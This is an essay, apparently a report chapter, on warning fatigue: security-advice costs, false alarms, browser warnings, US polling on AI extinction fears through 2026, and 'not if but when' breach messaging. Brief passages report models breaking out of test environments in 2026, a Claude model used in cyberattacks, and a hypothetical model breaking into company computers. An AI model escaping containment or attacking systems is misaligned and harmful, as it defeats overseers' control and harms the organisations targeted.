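Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, did not think that the advice was useless. He thought that it cost users more than it saved them, because everyone has to follow it every day while only a few people ever become victims. Advice is worth following only if:

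- Cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

One of his examples concerns phishing, in which criminals send people to a fake website to steal their passwords. Security experts told users to study each web address for signs of a fake, such as "paypa1" with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. Herley took an earlier estimate that 0.37 percent of users fell for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent 10 hours, or 600 minutes, sorting out the mess:

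- Average loss per user = 0.0037 × 600 = 2.22 minutes a year
- Cost of checking addresses for one minute a day = 365 minutes a year

Following the advice takes 164 times as much time as people lose to phishing, even if it prevents every attack. To break even, it would have to take about a third of a second a day.

The same figures help explain why frightening messages can leave readers unmoved. A warning usually describes the 10 hours a victim loses, but the average user loses 2.22 minutes, 270 times less. A reader who thinks "that probably won't happen to me" is correct, and a more vivid warning doesn't change the odds.

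Herley's inputs are rough, but his conclusion holds under some large changes to them. If people checked addresses for only one minute a week, following the advice would still take 23 times as much time as it saved. A minute a day would be worthwhile only if the average victim lost about 1,640 hours, most of a working year. Herley left out stolen money because American banks generally refunded it, and federal rules capped a customer's loss at $50 if the customer reported it within two days. These protections are much weaker when criminals trick people into sending the money themselves. Someone who loses their savings that way might gladly have spent a minute a day to prevent it.

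The calculation also changes when one person's mistake harms many others. If 1,000 employees each spend a minute a day checking addresses, 230 days a year, the company loses about 3,800 hours of work. A ransomware attack that stopped everyone from working for a week would lose it 40,000 hours, so checking saves time overall if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than about ten percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from checking addresses, but the company has a much better case for it than Herley's home user.

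Some of Herley's examples are out of date. He estimated that the typical user had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so giving each account its own password would almost quadruple the number to remember, for what he considered a minor reduction in risk. Since then, automated attacks with stolen passwords have made reuse more dangerous, and password managers have made unique passwords easier to use, so the benefit can now outweigh the effort.

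Herley doesn't show that users do anything like this calculation. Most have no idea what percentage of people fall for phishing. They probably notice that they ignored the advice last year and nothing happened, just as NIST's participants noticed that nobody they knew had been hacked. Learning this way is reasonable for common dangers but works badly for rare disasters, because almost everyone who ignores a warning about one is unharmed.

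If people refuse security advice for good reasons, the remedy is to improve the advice. "When we exaggerate all dangers we simply train users to ignore us," Herley wrote. He recommended measuring the harm people actually suffer, matching the effort to the risk, aiming advice at those most likely to become victims and withdrawing instructions that no longer help. He also wanted experts to rank their advice. The US government's list for home users had 51 tips, each leading to at least a page of text, so users had to guess which ones mattered.

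### False alarms

The false-alarm effect is a loss of trust in a warning source after the harms it predicted do not occur. People lose trust this way only after learning that the warnings are often wrong, whereas they can habituate even to a smoke alarm that is always right.

Browsers gave users many chances to learn that security warnings are usually false. A website's certificate is a digital document that lets a browser check it has reached the genuine site. The browser warns the user if the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't recognise. In 2009, Herley could find no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. Criminals rarely used certificates on their fake sites, so nearly all the warnings were about honest sites with careless owners. He concluded that approximately 100 percent of certificate warnings were false.

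Researchers have studied false alarms most closely in weather forecasting, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings end without a tornado in the warned area. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 percent more people in an area where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between areas. In a regional survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015), people who thought the warnings were inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter.

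JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and reached a different conclusion. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates were unrelated to their county's actual record. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. The surveys may have missed an effect that shows up in deaths, since people don't always act as they say. But areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully account for, so the size of the false-alarm effect remains uncertain.

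In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing temperatures improved both their compliance and their decisions. Someone who is told there is a 30 percent chance of ice and wakes to dry roads has no reason to think the forecaster was wrong.

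#### The Year 2000 problem

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read "00" as 1900 and miscalculated things such as interest payments and delivery dates. After years of warnings, governments and companies repaired or replaced their systems. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion. Only scattered failures occurred, and many people decided that the warnings had been a hoax.

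Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had started their Y2K repairs late and spent much less, yet also escaped disaster. This is a stronger argument than the absence of disaster alone, because it compares countries that heeded the warning with countries that largely did not. But countries that started late could use software that suppliers had already repaired, learn from others' work, and in some cases fall back on paper. Some of the spending was probably unnecessary, since companies that feared lawsuits had a strong reason to check more than they needed to.

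The Y2K problem was real. Staff at a Sheffield hospital had not properly corrected a computer for the date change, and in early 2000 it miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had also found many date errors in tests and fixed them before the deadline. These documented errors are much better evidence of the problem than the quiet New Year's Day. As with the Michelangelo virus, the lack of widespread damage could mean either that the warnings worked or that they exaggerated the threat.

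People who issue warnings about rare disasters can protect their credibility by stating probabilities beforehand, saying what they expect to see if people act, and publishing the faults that were found and repaired. They also need to admit when a warning was wrong. An IT department that warned of an attack staff never saw could tell them whether it blocked the attack or was mistaken.

### Warnings that most people heed

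By 2013, many security experts believed that people would click through almost any warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this in *Alice in Warningland*, using data that Firefox and Chrome users had agreed to share. They recorded how people responded to about 25 million real warnings in May and June 2013.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
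| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People obeyed five of these six kinds of warning at least two-thirds of the time. They obeyed much less often in earlier laboratory experiments, partly because those experiments tested older designs and partly because the setting affected how participants behaved. In one experiment, more than 40 percent of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

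The table also fits the research on false alarms. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on Google's list of dangerous sites, which was almost always right, while many certificate warnings were still false.

But false alarms can't explain why users clicked through Chrome's certificate warning so much more often than Firefox's. One reason may be that Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. Her click-through rate would be 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome, although she behaved the same way in both. The repeated warnings may also have worn Chrome users out.

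Chrome users showed signs of habituation to certificate warnings. Unrecognised issuers caused 56 percent of these warnings, and users clicked through 82 percent of them, with half of those clicks coming within about 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused far fewer warnings. Users clicked through 57 percent of those, and the median click came about a second later. The most common warning was therefore also the one people dismissed fastest and most often. Habituation would explain this pattern, but people may also have hesitated over expired certificates because the warning surprised them on a site they had visited before without trouble.

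Adrienne Porter Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues at Google then tried to improve Chrome's warning. They tested six versions in the browser, varying the images, the style and the number of steps needed to continue, and recorded 130,754 showings. Felt reported in the slides for a talk, *Improving Chrome's Security Warnings*, that showing Firefox's design in Chrome cut the click-through rate from 68 to 56 percent, compared with 33 percent in Firefox itself. Design therefore accounted for about a third of the gap between the browsers.

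Felt's team also asked people online how they would respond to a malware warning on different sites. 5 percent would continue to a little-known site, but 38 percent would continue to a famous one such as YouTube, often because they had used it for years without harm. Their confidence was reasonable but could mislead them, since a trustworthy site can accidentally load an infected advertisement. A sentence explaining this in the warning might correct their mistake, but more alarming language wouldn't.

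Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had just obeyed or ignored a real warning (*An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*). People gave many reasons, which varied with the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The survey probably missed some habituation, because people can't report a process they aren't aware of. Even so, the finding is a good reason to doubt that modern browser warnings fail mainly because people have seen too many.

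Browser makers have begun to limit how often they show warnings. In October 2026, Chrome started asking all its users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). In 2015, when only 30 to 45 percent of page visits in Chrome used encryption, such a warning would have interrupted people constantly. By 2020, 95 to 99 percent did. Warning about every unencrypted page would still have been disruptive, so Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites the user visits regularly, and it doesn't warn about private sites, such as those on office networks. In a trial before the launch, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week and 95 percent of users saw fewer than three, which gave them little chance to get used to the warnings (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, *HTTPS by default*,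 2025).

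## Whether repeated AI warnings are being ignored

Login records can't show whether the public has grown numb to warnings about AI, so researchers must look for other signs. If people are ignoring the warnings, each new one should draw less attention than the last, and concern should eventually fall. If people think past warnings were wrong, their trust in the people who issued them should decline. Concern might also stay high without leading to action, which looks like numbness but may have another cause, such as doubt that calling a legislator would achieve anything.

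Americans are at least as worried about AI as they were in 2023, and a warning in September 2026 reached a very large audience. But few rank AI among the problems that matter most to them, and even fewer have done anything about it.

### Trends in concern

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited. The share was 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52 percent by August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, including in the most recent survey in June 2026.

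The share of people worried about AI in Pew's surveys has stayed flat since 2023 even as warnings multiplied, but that may not mean people have become numb to them. Pew's question has only three answers, so a person who goes from uneasy to terrified gives the same answer both times. Worry did grow on a narrower question, with the share who expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years rising from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026.

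The polling company YouGov has asked about extinction, which neither of those questions covers. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2025) repeated the question, and MarketingProfs, a trade publisher, reported another YouGov result from late 2024.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
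|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The fall from 46 to 36 percent is too large to be sampling error, and it followed the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. It is the best evidence that the public grew numb to such warnings. The fall could reflect habituation, or a false-alarm effect among people who discovered ChatGPT in early 2023 and then saw nothing terrible happen. But most of it had reversed by June 2025, even though the warnings continued.

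Gallup (2026) also reports that attitudes to AI cooled after improving for two years. According to Semafor, the share of respondents in the same survey who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to nearly 40 percent in 2026. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent in April 2025.

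YouGov's panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, which can skew the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excluded all such polls and compared five that had recruited people at random. In all five, more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. A skewed panel does not reliably show how many people are worried, but it can still show whether the number is rising if the skew stays the same.

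The national average also hides a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, compared with 61 and 44 percent in 2026. Repetition alone can't explain the split, since both groups lived through the same years of warnings. Conservatives may have grown numb while liberals did not, or each group may have followed its own politicians and news sources.

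#### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters get very different answers depending on how they ask about extinction. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters in June and found that 27 percent thought extinction from AI was likely. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports two more polls, one for Yahoo News and one for Politico.

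| Poll | Date | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| Politico | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo News | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | June 2026 | Extinction from AI is likely | 27% |

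Even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent may reasonably be very concerned, because everyone would die. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* objected that the wording of YouGov's question probably biases the results. Any such bias matters less for a trend, as long as the wording stays the same.

Comparing polls carelessly can suggest a false trend. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. In late September, 64 percent said so in a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two pollsters used different panels and wording, so the seven-point gap does not establish that concern fell after the loudest warnings so far.

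### The September 2026 warnings

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence and acting irresponsibly. Within a day, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "more than ten per cent within the next decade".

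News organisations around the world covered the exchange, and on 12 September Vox ran an article titled "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". That day Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for deliberately slowing gains in AI capability. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk each endorsed the idea. President Trump, asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, said he had none and that his worry was failing to win at AI. He later called such fears a hoax. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, calling for mandatory safeguards and testing.

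Politico's pollster questioned 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that AI would someday destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Forty-eight percent wanted to pause development, and 31 percent wanted to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

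It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. The SmarterArticles post states that the week changed the poll results, but it compares Politico's poll only with a Yahoo News poll from October 2025 that asked a different question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. Quinnipiac did repeat a question, and the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 percent in March and 53 percent in September. The warnings therefore seem not to have changed how people view AI in their own lives, which is not surprising, since Coxon and Hubinger were not talking about daily life.

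#### Attention to each warning

Coxon's posts would not have spread so widely if the public had stopped noticing warnings. However, a view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen. One widely shared warning also can't establish a trend, because a fair measure would count every warning, including those that hardly anyone saw.

Research on habituation suggests another reason for caution, since people pay attention again when a familiar warning changes. This one was unusual because it came from a researcher who had just quit his job, and a colleague who had kept his job publicly agreed. Readers may have noticed it for that reason and still ignored the next open letter.

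Search data go back further. Trippenbach and colleagues examined searches up to the autumn of 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and an international summit on AI safety in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. This doesn't look like habituation, because there was hardly any response to begin with. But people worried about extinction may search for other terms.

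### Trust in the people who warn

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent in a year. These figures are low, but they measure trust in the people who build and sell AI, and someone who distrusts Altman may worry more about AI for that reason.

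Politico's poll is more relevant because it measures whether people think AI leaders believe their own warnings, and about half of respondents said they do. There is no earlier figure to show whether that share is falling. A good poll would also include separate questions about company executives, academic scientists and researchers who have resigned, because these groups have different things to gain from issuing warnings.

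Critics soon questioned Coxon's standing. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, wrote that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most. According to the headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he spent three years at the lab, while Ali (2026) wrote that the three years covered both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Tenbarge is right, Coxon knew less about Anthropic than many readers assumed, though he still had years of experience with the work he was warning about. Tenbarge also sees such warnings as a way to build hype, which is a separate criticism from saying they are wrong.

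### The false-alarm charge

Sceptics often cite GPT-2 as an example of an AI warning that came to nothing. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a passage of text, but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

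OpenAI's warning was a false alarm for GPT-2 itself. GPT-2's text often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, so anyone who concluded in 2020 that OpenAI had exaggerated was right. The harms OpenAI described came with later models. By 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had counted more than 1,000 websites that published AI-written news with little human oversight. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations.

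This only partly justifies the original warning. A company that warned about every model it built would eventually be right, as would a forecaster who predicted rain every day. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and presented it partly as practice for stronger models. It would have been fairer to tell the public that GPT-2 was probably harmless but that its successors might not be.

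The other example is the pause letter of March 2023, which argued that nobody could understand or reliably control the systems that laboratories were racing to build, and asked for time to write shared safety rules. The laboratories went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4 and no catastrophe followed, but the letter had not predicted one by any date. In the summer of 2026, models broke out of their test environments, which supports the letter's claim about control but doesn't show whether a six-month pause would have helped.

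The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against warnings like Hubinger's. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent and another at 1 percent. If the decade passes safely, someone who found them equally credible at the start should favour the second by only 52 to 48, because the first had given a safe decade a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. A safe decade would count heavily against a person who had called extinction nearly certain by then, but hardly at all against Hubinger.

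Most listeners won't do this calculation, and some warnings make it harder. In a BBC interview, Coxon gave a timeline of two years in the worst case, and of six months to a year in one scenario involving swarms of AI agents. Many listeners will remember the worst case as a forecast. If September 2028 passes without incident, critics will cite this warning alongside GPT-2 and the pause letter. Stating the probability alongside the date would help, as it did in the road-salting experiment.

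### Concern that leads to little

In a poll by The Argument, 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. So at least 21 percent of voters, more than three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely, named two other issues as more important. Some may have been thinking of the distant future, and others may have answered "likely" without much thought.

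Trippenbach and colleagues report a similar result from Europe and the United States. In June 2025 their organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and people ranked AI below problems including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Surveys from before ChatGPT also found that AI was a low priority for the public. AI had never been a high priority, so the public didn't lose interest because of too many warnings.

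The SmarterArticles post offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion, noting that AI was missing from the 16 problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of national worries, where healthcare ranked first. But Gallup's staff choose the list, so AI's absence reflects what they thought worth asking about. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They could say the same about every other goal on the list, however, so the result doesn't show how they rank AI against those goals.

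Political action has been small but not shrinking. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The campaign group PauseAI called it the largest protest so far about AI safety. The SmarterArticles post treats the march as the most exact measure of public inaction, although it took place more than six months before Coxon resigned. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said that each protest had been bigger than the last. If so, turnout is growing, which is the opposite of what numbness would predict.

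Legislators did more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. They had announced it on 3 September, before Coxon's post, so the post could not have prompted it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. Voters seem more willing to act on data centres near their homes than on AI risks that affect everyone.

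People can be alarmed about other subjects, too, without acting on it. The forum discussion about YouGov's question mentions a survey in which more than half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet support for European green parties has not surged. Using a chatbot also doesn't show that someone's fear is insincere, though the SmarterArticles post implies it does. About one in four Americans use chatbots daily, according to a second survey by the Pew Research Center (2026). If they stopped, they would lose something every day and do almost nothing to prevent extinction. Familiarity doesn't seem to calm people much either. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup found wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful about AI.

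The low priority voters give AI could change suddenly. In a conversation about The Argument's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

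### Why numbness is hard to measure

In the experiment with risky phone apps, the danger stayed the same throughout, so repetition was a natural explanation when students began to ignore the warnings. The danger from AI has changed as models have become more capable every year, and warnings have arrived together with real incidents.

Polls can miss fatigue with AI warnings because other events also change how concerned people are. Suppose one year's warnings raise concern by 6 points. The next year people are tired of them, and the same number of warnings raises it by only 2, but a model also breaks into a company's computers, which adds 4 points. Polls would show a 6-point rise in both years, even though the warnings had lost two-thirds of their effect. Conversely, if useful new products lower concern by 4 points in a year, warnings could seem to be losing their effect when they work as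 well as ever.

An experiment could separate these effects. Each year, researchers would show the same warning to a new random sample and nothing to a comparison group. Both groups would have lived through the same incidents and used the same products, so the difference between them would measure the warning's effect. If that difference shrank from year to year, it would suggest the warning was wearing out, but researchers would have to check whether people were already so worried that they had little room to become more so.

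Hoes and Gilardi came close to testing by accident whether AI warnings lose their effect over time. Their headlines about AI causing human extinction had almost the same effect on Americans in February 2024 as on a new sample that June, but four months is too short to reveal much. Repeating the experiment now with the same headlines would show whether nearly three years of warnings have weakened their effect.

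That design would not show why warnings were losing their effect. To learn that, researchers would need to follow the same people for a year or more, sending some of them a warning every week and others only one. Everyone would then receive a final warning, in a familiar form for half of them and an unfamiliar one for the rest. If the unfamiliar form worked better on the people who had seen many warnings, the cause would probably be habituation. If neither form worked and those people had also come to distrust the senders, a false-alarm effect would be more likely. Researchers would also need to measure actions, such as calls to a legislator's office, since people can keep telling pollsters they are very concerned long after they have stopped paying attention.

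## Telling people that harm is inevitable

Resignation is the belief that nobody can prevent a harm and that acting is therefore pointless. It can lead people to do nothing even when they notice a warning and trust its sender. Inevitability messages, which warn that a harm will happen whatever people do, might encourage resignation. The best-known example in computer security is "not if but when", and some warnings about AI are similar.

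The people who popularized the phrase wanted companies to prepare, but someone who hears it without instructions could just as easily decide not to bother.

### The origins of "not if but when"

American officials used the phrase about terrorism long before it became common at security conferences. In May 2002, eight months after the September 11 attacks, Guggenheim reported in *Cheney*, an Associated Press article, that Vice President Dick Cheney thought another attack was "not a matter of if, but when". The next day, FBI director Robert Mueller told district attorneys that terrorists would strike again and "we will not be able to stop it", according to PBS (2002). The government still kept spending heavily on prevention.

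In computer security, the idea that harm is inevitable was already familiar inside government by December 2010. That month, Debora Plunkett, who was in charge of protecting sensitive networks at the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was "no such thing as 'secure' any more", Fox News reported.

The version of this message that caught on came from Dmitri Alperovitch, who led threat research at the antivirus company McAfee. His August 2011 white paper, *Revealed*, described a five-year spying campaign. McAfee had gained access to a server that the intruders used and identified 72 victims from its logs, including the United Nations and 13 defence contractors. Alperovitch then made a much broader claim, dividing the world's 2,000 largest companies into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know".

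The 72 victims couldn't support that claim, since many were governments or non-profits. Alperovitch was relying on his experience of other break-ins, most of which the victims had kept secret. His two categories also ruled out contrary evidence, because a company that searched its network and found nothing would fall into the second. This is FUD in the strict sense, even if he was right about many companies.

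Alperovitch's own data gave some reason for hope. The logs recorded 38 organisations under attack in 2009, 17 in 2010 and 9 in 2011, and he thought countermeasures against these intruders' tools probably explained the fall. The intruders switched to other tools, so the defenders had only partly succeeded.

In a March 2012 speech to the security industry, Mueller said that it was no longer a question of "if" but of "when" and "how often", and that there were only two types of companies, "those that have been hacked, and those that will ...". Alperovitch had made a claim about past break-ins, and Mueller turned it into a prediction. Mueller also made a request, which is much harder to repeat than his line about two types of companies. Associated Press (2012) reported that he asked companies to tell the FBI about attacks, and promised to respect their privacy and not disrupt their work.

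By 2019 Alperovitch had changed his mind. He told Fortune that there was now a third type of company, one that can successfully defend itself (Hackett, 2019, *What Separates the Hacks and the Hack-Nots*). Hackett calls the old slogan a "huff of resignation". He also notes that Alperovitch had since co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, so one could take the new version as a sales pitch.

There is better evidence for the third type than Alperovitch's word. In 2017 Russia released NotPetya, which wiped computers and cost companies such as Maersk and Merck billions of dollars. Richard Clarke, a former White House security adviser, pointed out that Boeing, DowDuPont and Johnson & Johnson also did business in Ukraine, where the attack began, but escaped damage. They had patched the flaw it exploited. Clarke and his co-author Robert Knake also compared health insurers. Anthem lost about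 78 million customer records in 2015, while two of its largest rivals together lost about 12,000 over five years. Some of the unharmed companies may have been lucky or may have missed a theft, but luck alone doesn't explain why the patched ones survived NotPetya.

### How the slogan can be true and still mislead

Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of a serious breach each year. Its chance of at least one breach over a longer period is:

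- Chance of a breach within *n* years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ⁿ

A company with a 10 percent chance of a breach each year has a 65 percent chance of at least one in ten years and a 96 percent chance in thirty, so "not if but when" is nearly right. If better security halves the yearly chance to 5 percent, the company still has a 79 percent chance of a breach within thirty years, and a speaker could still tell its directors that it was only a matter of time. But they should expect one or two breaches in that period instead of three. If their staff also learn to detect intruders sooner, each breach will cost less.

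Individuals face the same problem, and theories of fear appeals suggest how it might affect them. The online shop's customer who received clear instructions scored 27 on Rogers's sum, and she changed her passwords because her efficacy of 18 exceeded the threat of 15. Suppose the shop had also told her that criminals will get into her accounts sooner or later. Her estimate of the likelihood might rise from 7 to 10, and her confidence in the remedy might drop from 9 to 3. Rogers's sum would fall only to 24, but in Witte's model the threat would now be 18 and her efficacy 12, so she would start controlling her fear instead of the danger.

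She might instead believe that new passwords would limit the damage when a theft comes. Her faith in the remedy would then stay at 9, and Rogers's sum would rise to 30. The invented scores can't show which reading of the message is more common, but they do show that the effect depends on whether she thinks only the theft is inevitable or the damage is too.

### "Assume breach" as an engineering rule

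When Plunkett made her remark in 2010, she also said that engineers had to build systems on the assumption that adversaries would get in, and adjust accordingly. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, did not consider this a great revelation, because good designers had always used several layers of protection to limit intrusions and find out who was behind them.

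Security engineers follow a rule called "assume breach", which means working as if an intruder is already inside the system. The NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) recommends that defenders who make this assumption refuse access by default, give each person and device only the access they need, and record everything and check for signs of trouble.

The NSA gave three examples. In the first, a thief steals an employee's password and logs in from his own laptop. An older network might let him in, but this one doesn't recognise the laptop, so it blocks him and records the attempt. In the second, the thief takes over the employee's own computer, which the network does recognise. He gets some data, but engineers have divided the network into parts, so he can't move freely between them. In the third, someone hides malicious code in a product the organisation has bought. The network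 blocks unapproved outgoing connections, so the code probably can't contact its author.

In each case the engineers assume the attacker will get past one step, and they make the next one harder. The NSA warned that administrators, too, may tire of always assuming a breach, and that the benefits shrink if they apply the approach less consistently. The US Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* still listed "assume breach" as a principle in January 2026.

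An office worker can't divide her company's network into parts, so "assume breach" gives her nothing to do at work. At home, she can follow a version of it. If she assumes that some company will eventually lose one of her passwords, she can use a different password for each account, so that a thief gets into only one. If she assumes that someone will steal her identity details, she can freeze her credit file, which makes it hard for anyone to borrow money in her name. A public warning could tell people that a company will probably lose one of their passwords, so they should use a different password for each account.

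The rule doesn't help with every breach. Nobody can take back a stolen medical record, and a patient can do little to limit the damage once strangers have read it.

### What people do after a breach

If constant talk of inevitable breaches had made people resigned, we would expect many victims to say that there was no point in acting. But victims usually don't know about the breach. In *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues looked up the email addresses of 413 people in Have I Been Pwned and found that 73 percent had been in at least one breach. They then showed each victim up to three of these breaches, and in 74 percent of cases the person hadn't known about it.

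People can miss the news of even the largest breaches. In a study of 303 people's web browsing, only 16 percent had visited a page about any of six major security incidents between 2014 and 2017. Of 59 participants whose records Equifax probably held, 15 read about its breach online.

Mayer and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to take various steps, and 108 of them answered a second survey about six months later. For each step, the table leaves out people who had already taken it or had no reason to.

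| Step | Said they were very likely to | Reported doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stolen password | 58% | 34% |
| Change the same password on other accounts | 48% | 34% |
| Delete the account | 30% | 23% |
| Switch on two-step login | 31% | 12% |
| Freeze their credit | 14% | 5% |

These are people's own reports, but a study of real logins found a similar figure for passwords. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used data from 249 people who had let researchers record scrambled versions of the passwords they typed at home in 2017 and 2018. Of the 63 who had an account on a site that announced a breach, 21 changed their password afterwards. Eight did so within three months, according to the paper's detailed results, although its introduction gives 15.

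Most of the breached accounts were at Yahoo, which had announced that its breach affected every account. Even so, 31 of the 49 Yahoo users never changed their password. Across all the breached sites, 21 participants did change their password, and they had on average 30 other accounts with a similar one. Within a month, 14 of them had changed at least one of these similar passwords, but only four each on average. More than half of the 249 participants were students, and over a quarter had jobs that involved programming, so the general public may well do worse.

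#### How quickly reactions fade

Customers react when they learn that a company has lost their data, but usually not for long. Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, found that Indian customers' digital payments fell by 9 percent relative to cash after a breach at a food delivery company. The gap had disappeared three months later. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had weaker effects.

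Members of a website for people seeking affairs had a lot to lose when its data was breached. In *When the Data Are Out*, Turjeman and Feinberg (2024) found that after the breach, members searched less and sent fewer messages, and more of them deleted their photos. By the third week, they were showing signs of going back to normal.

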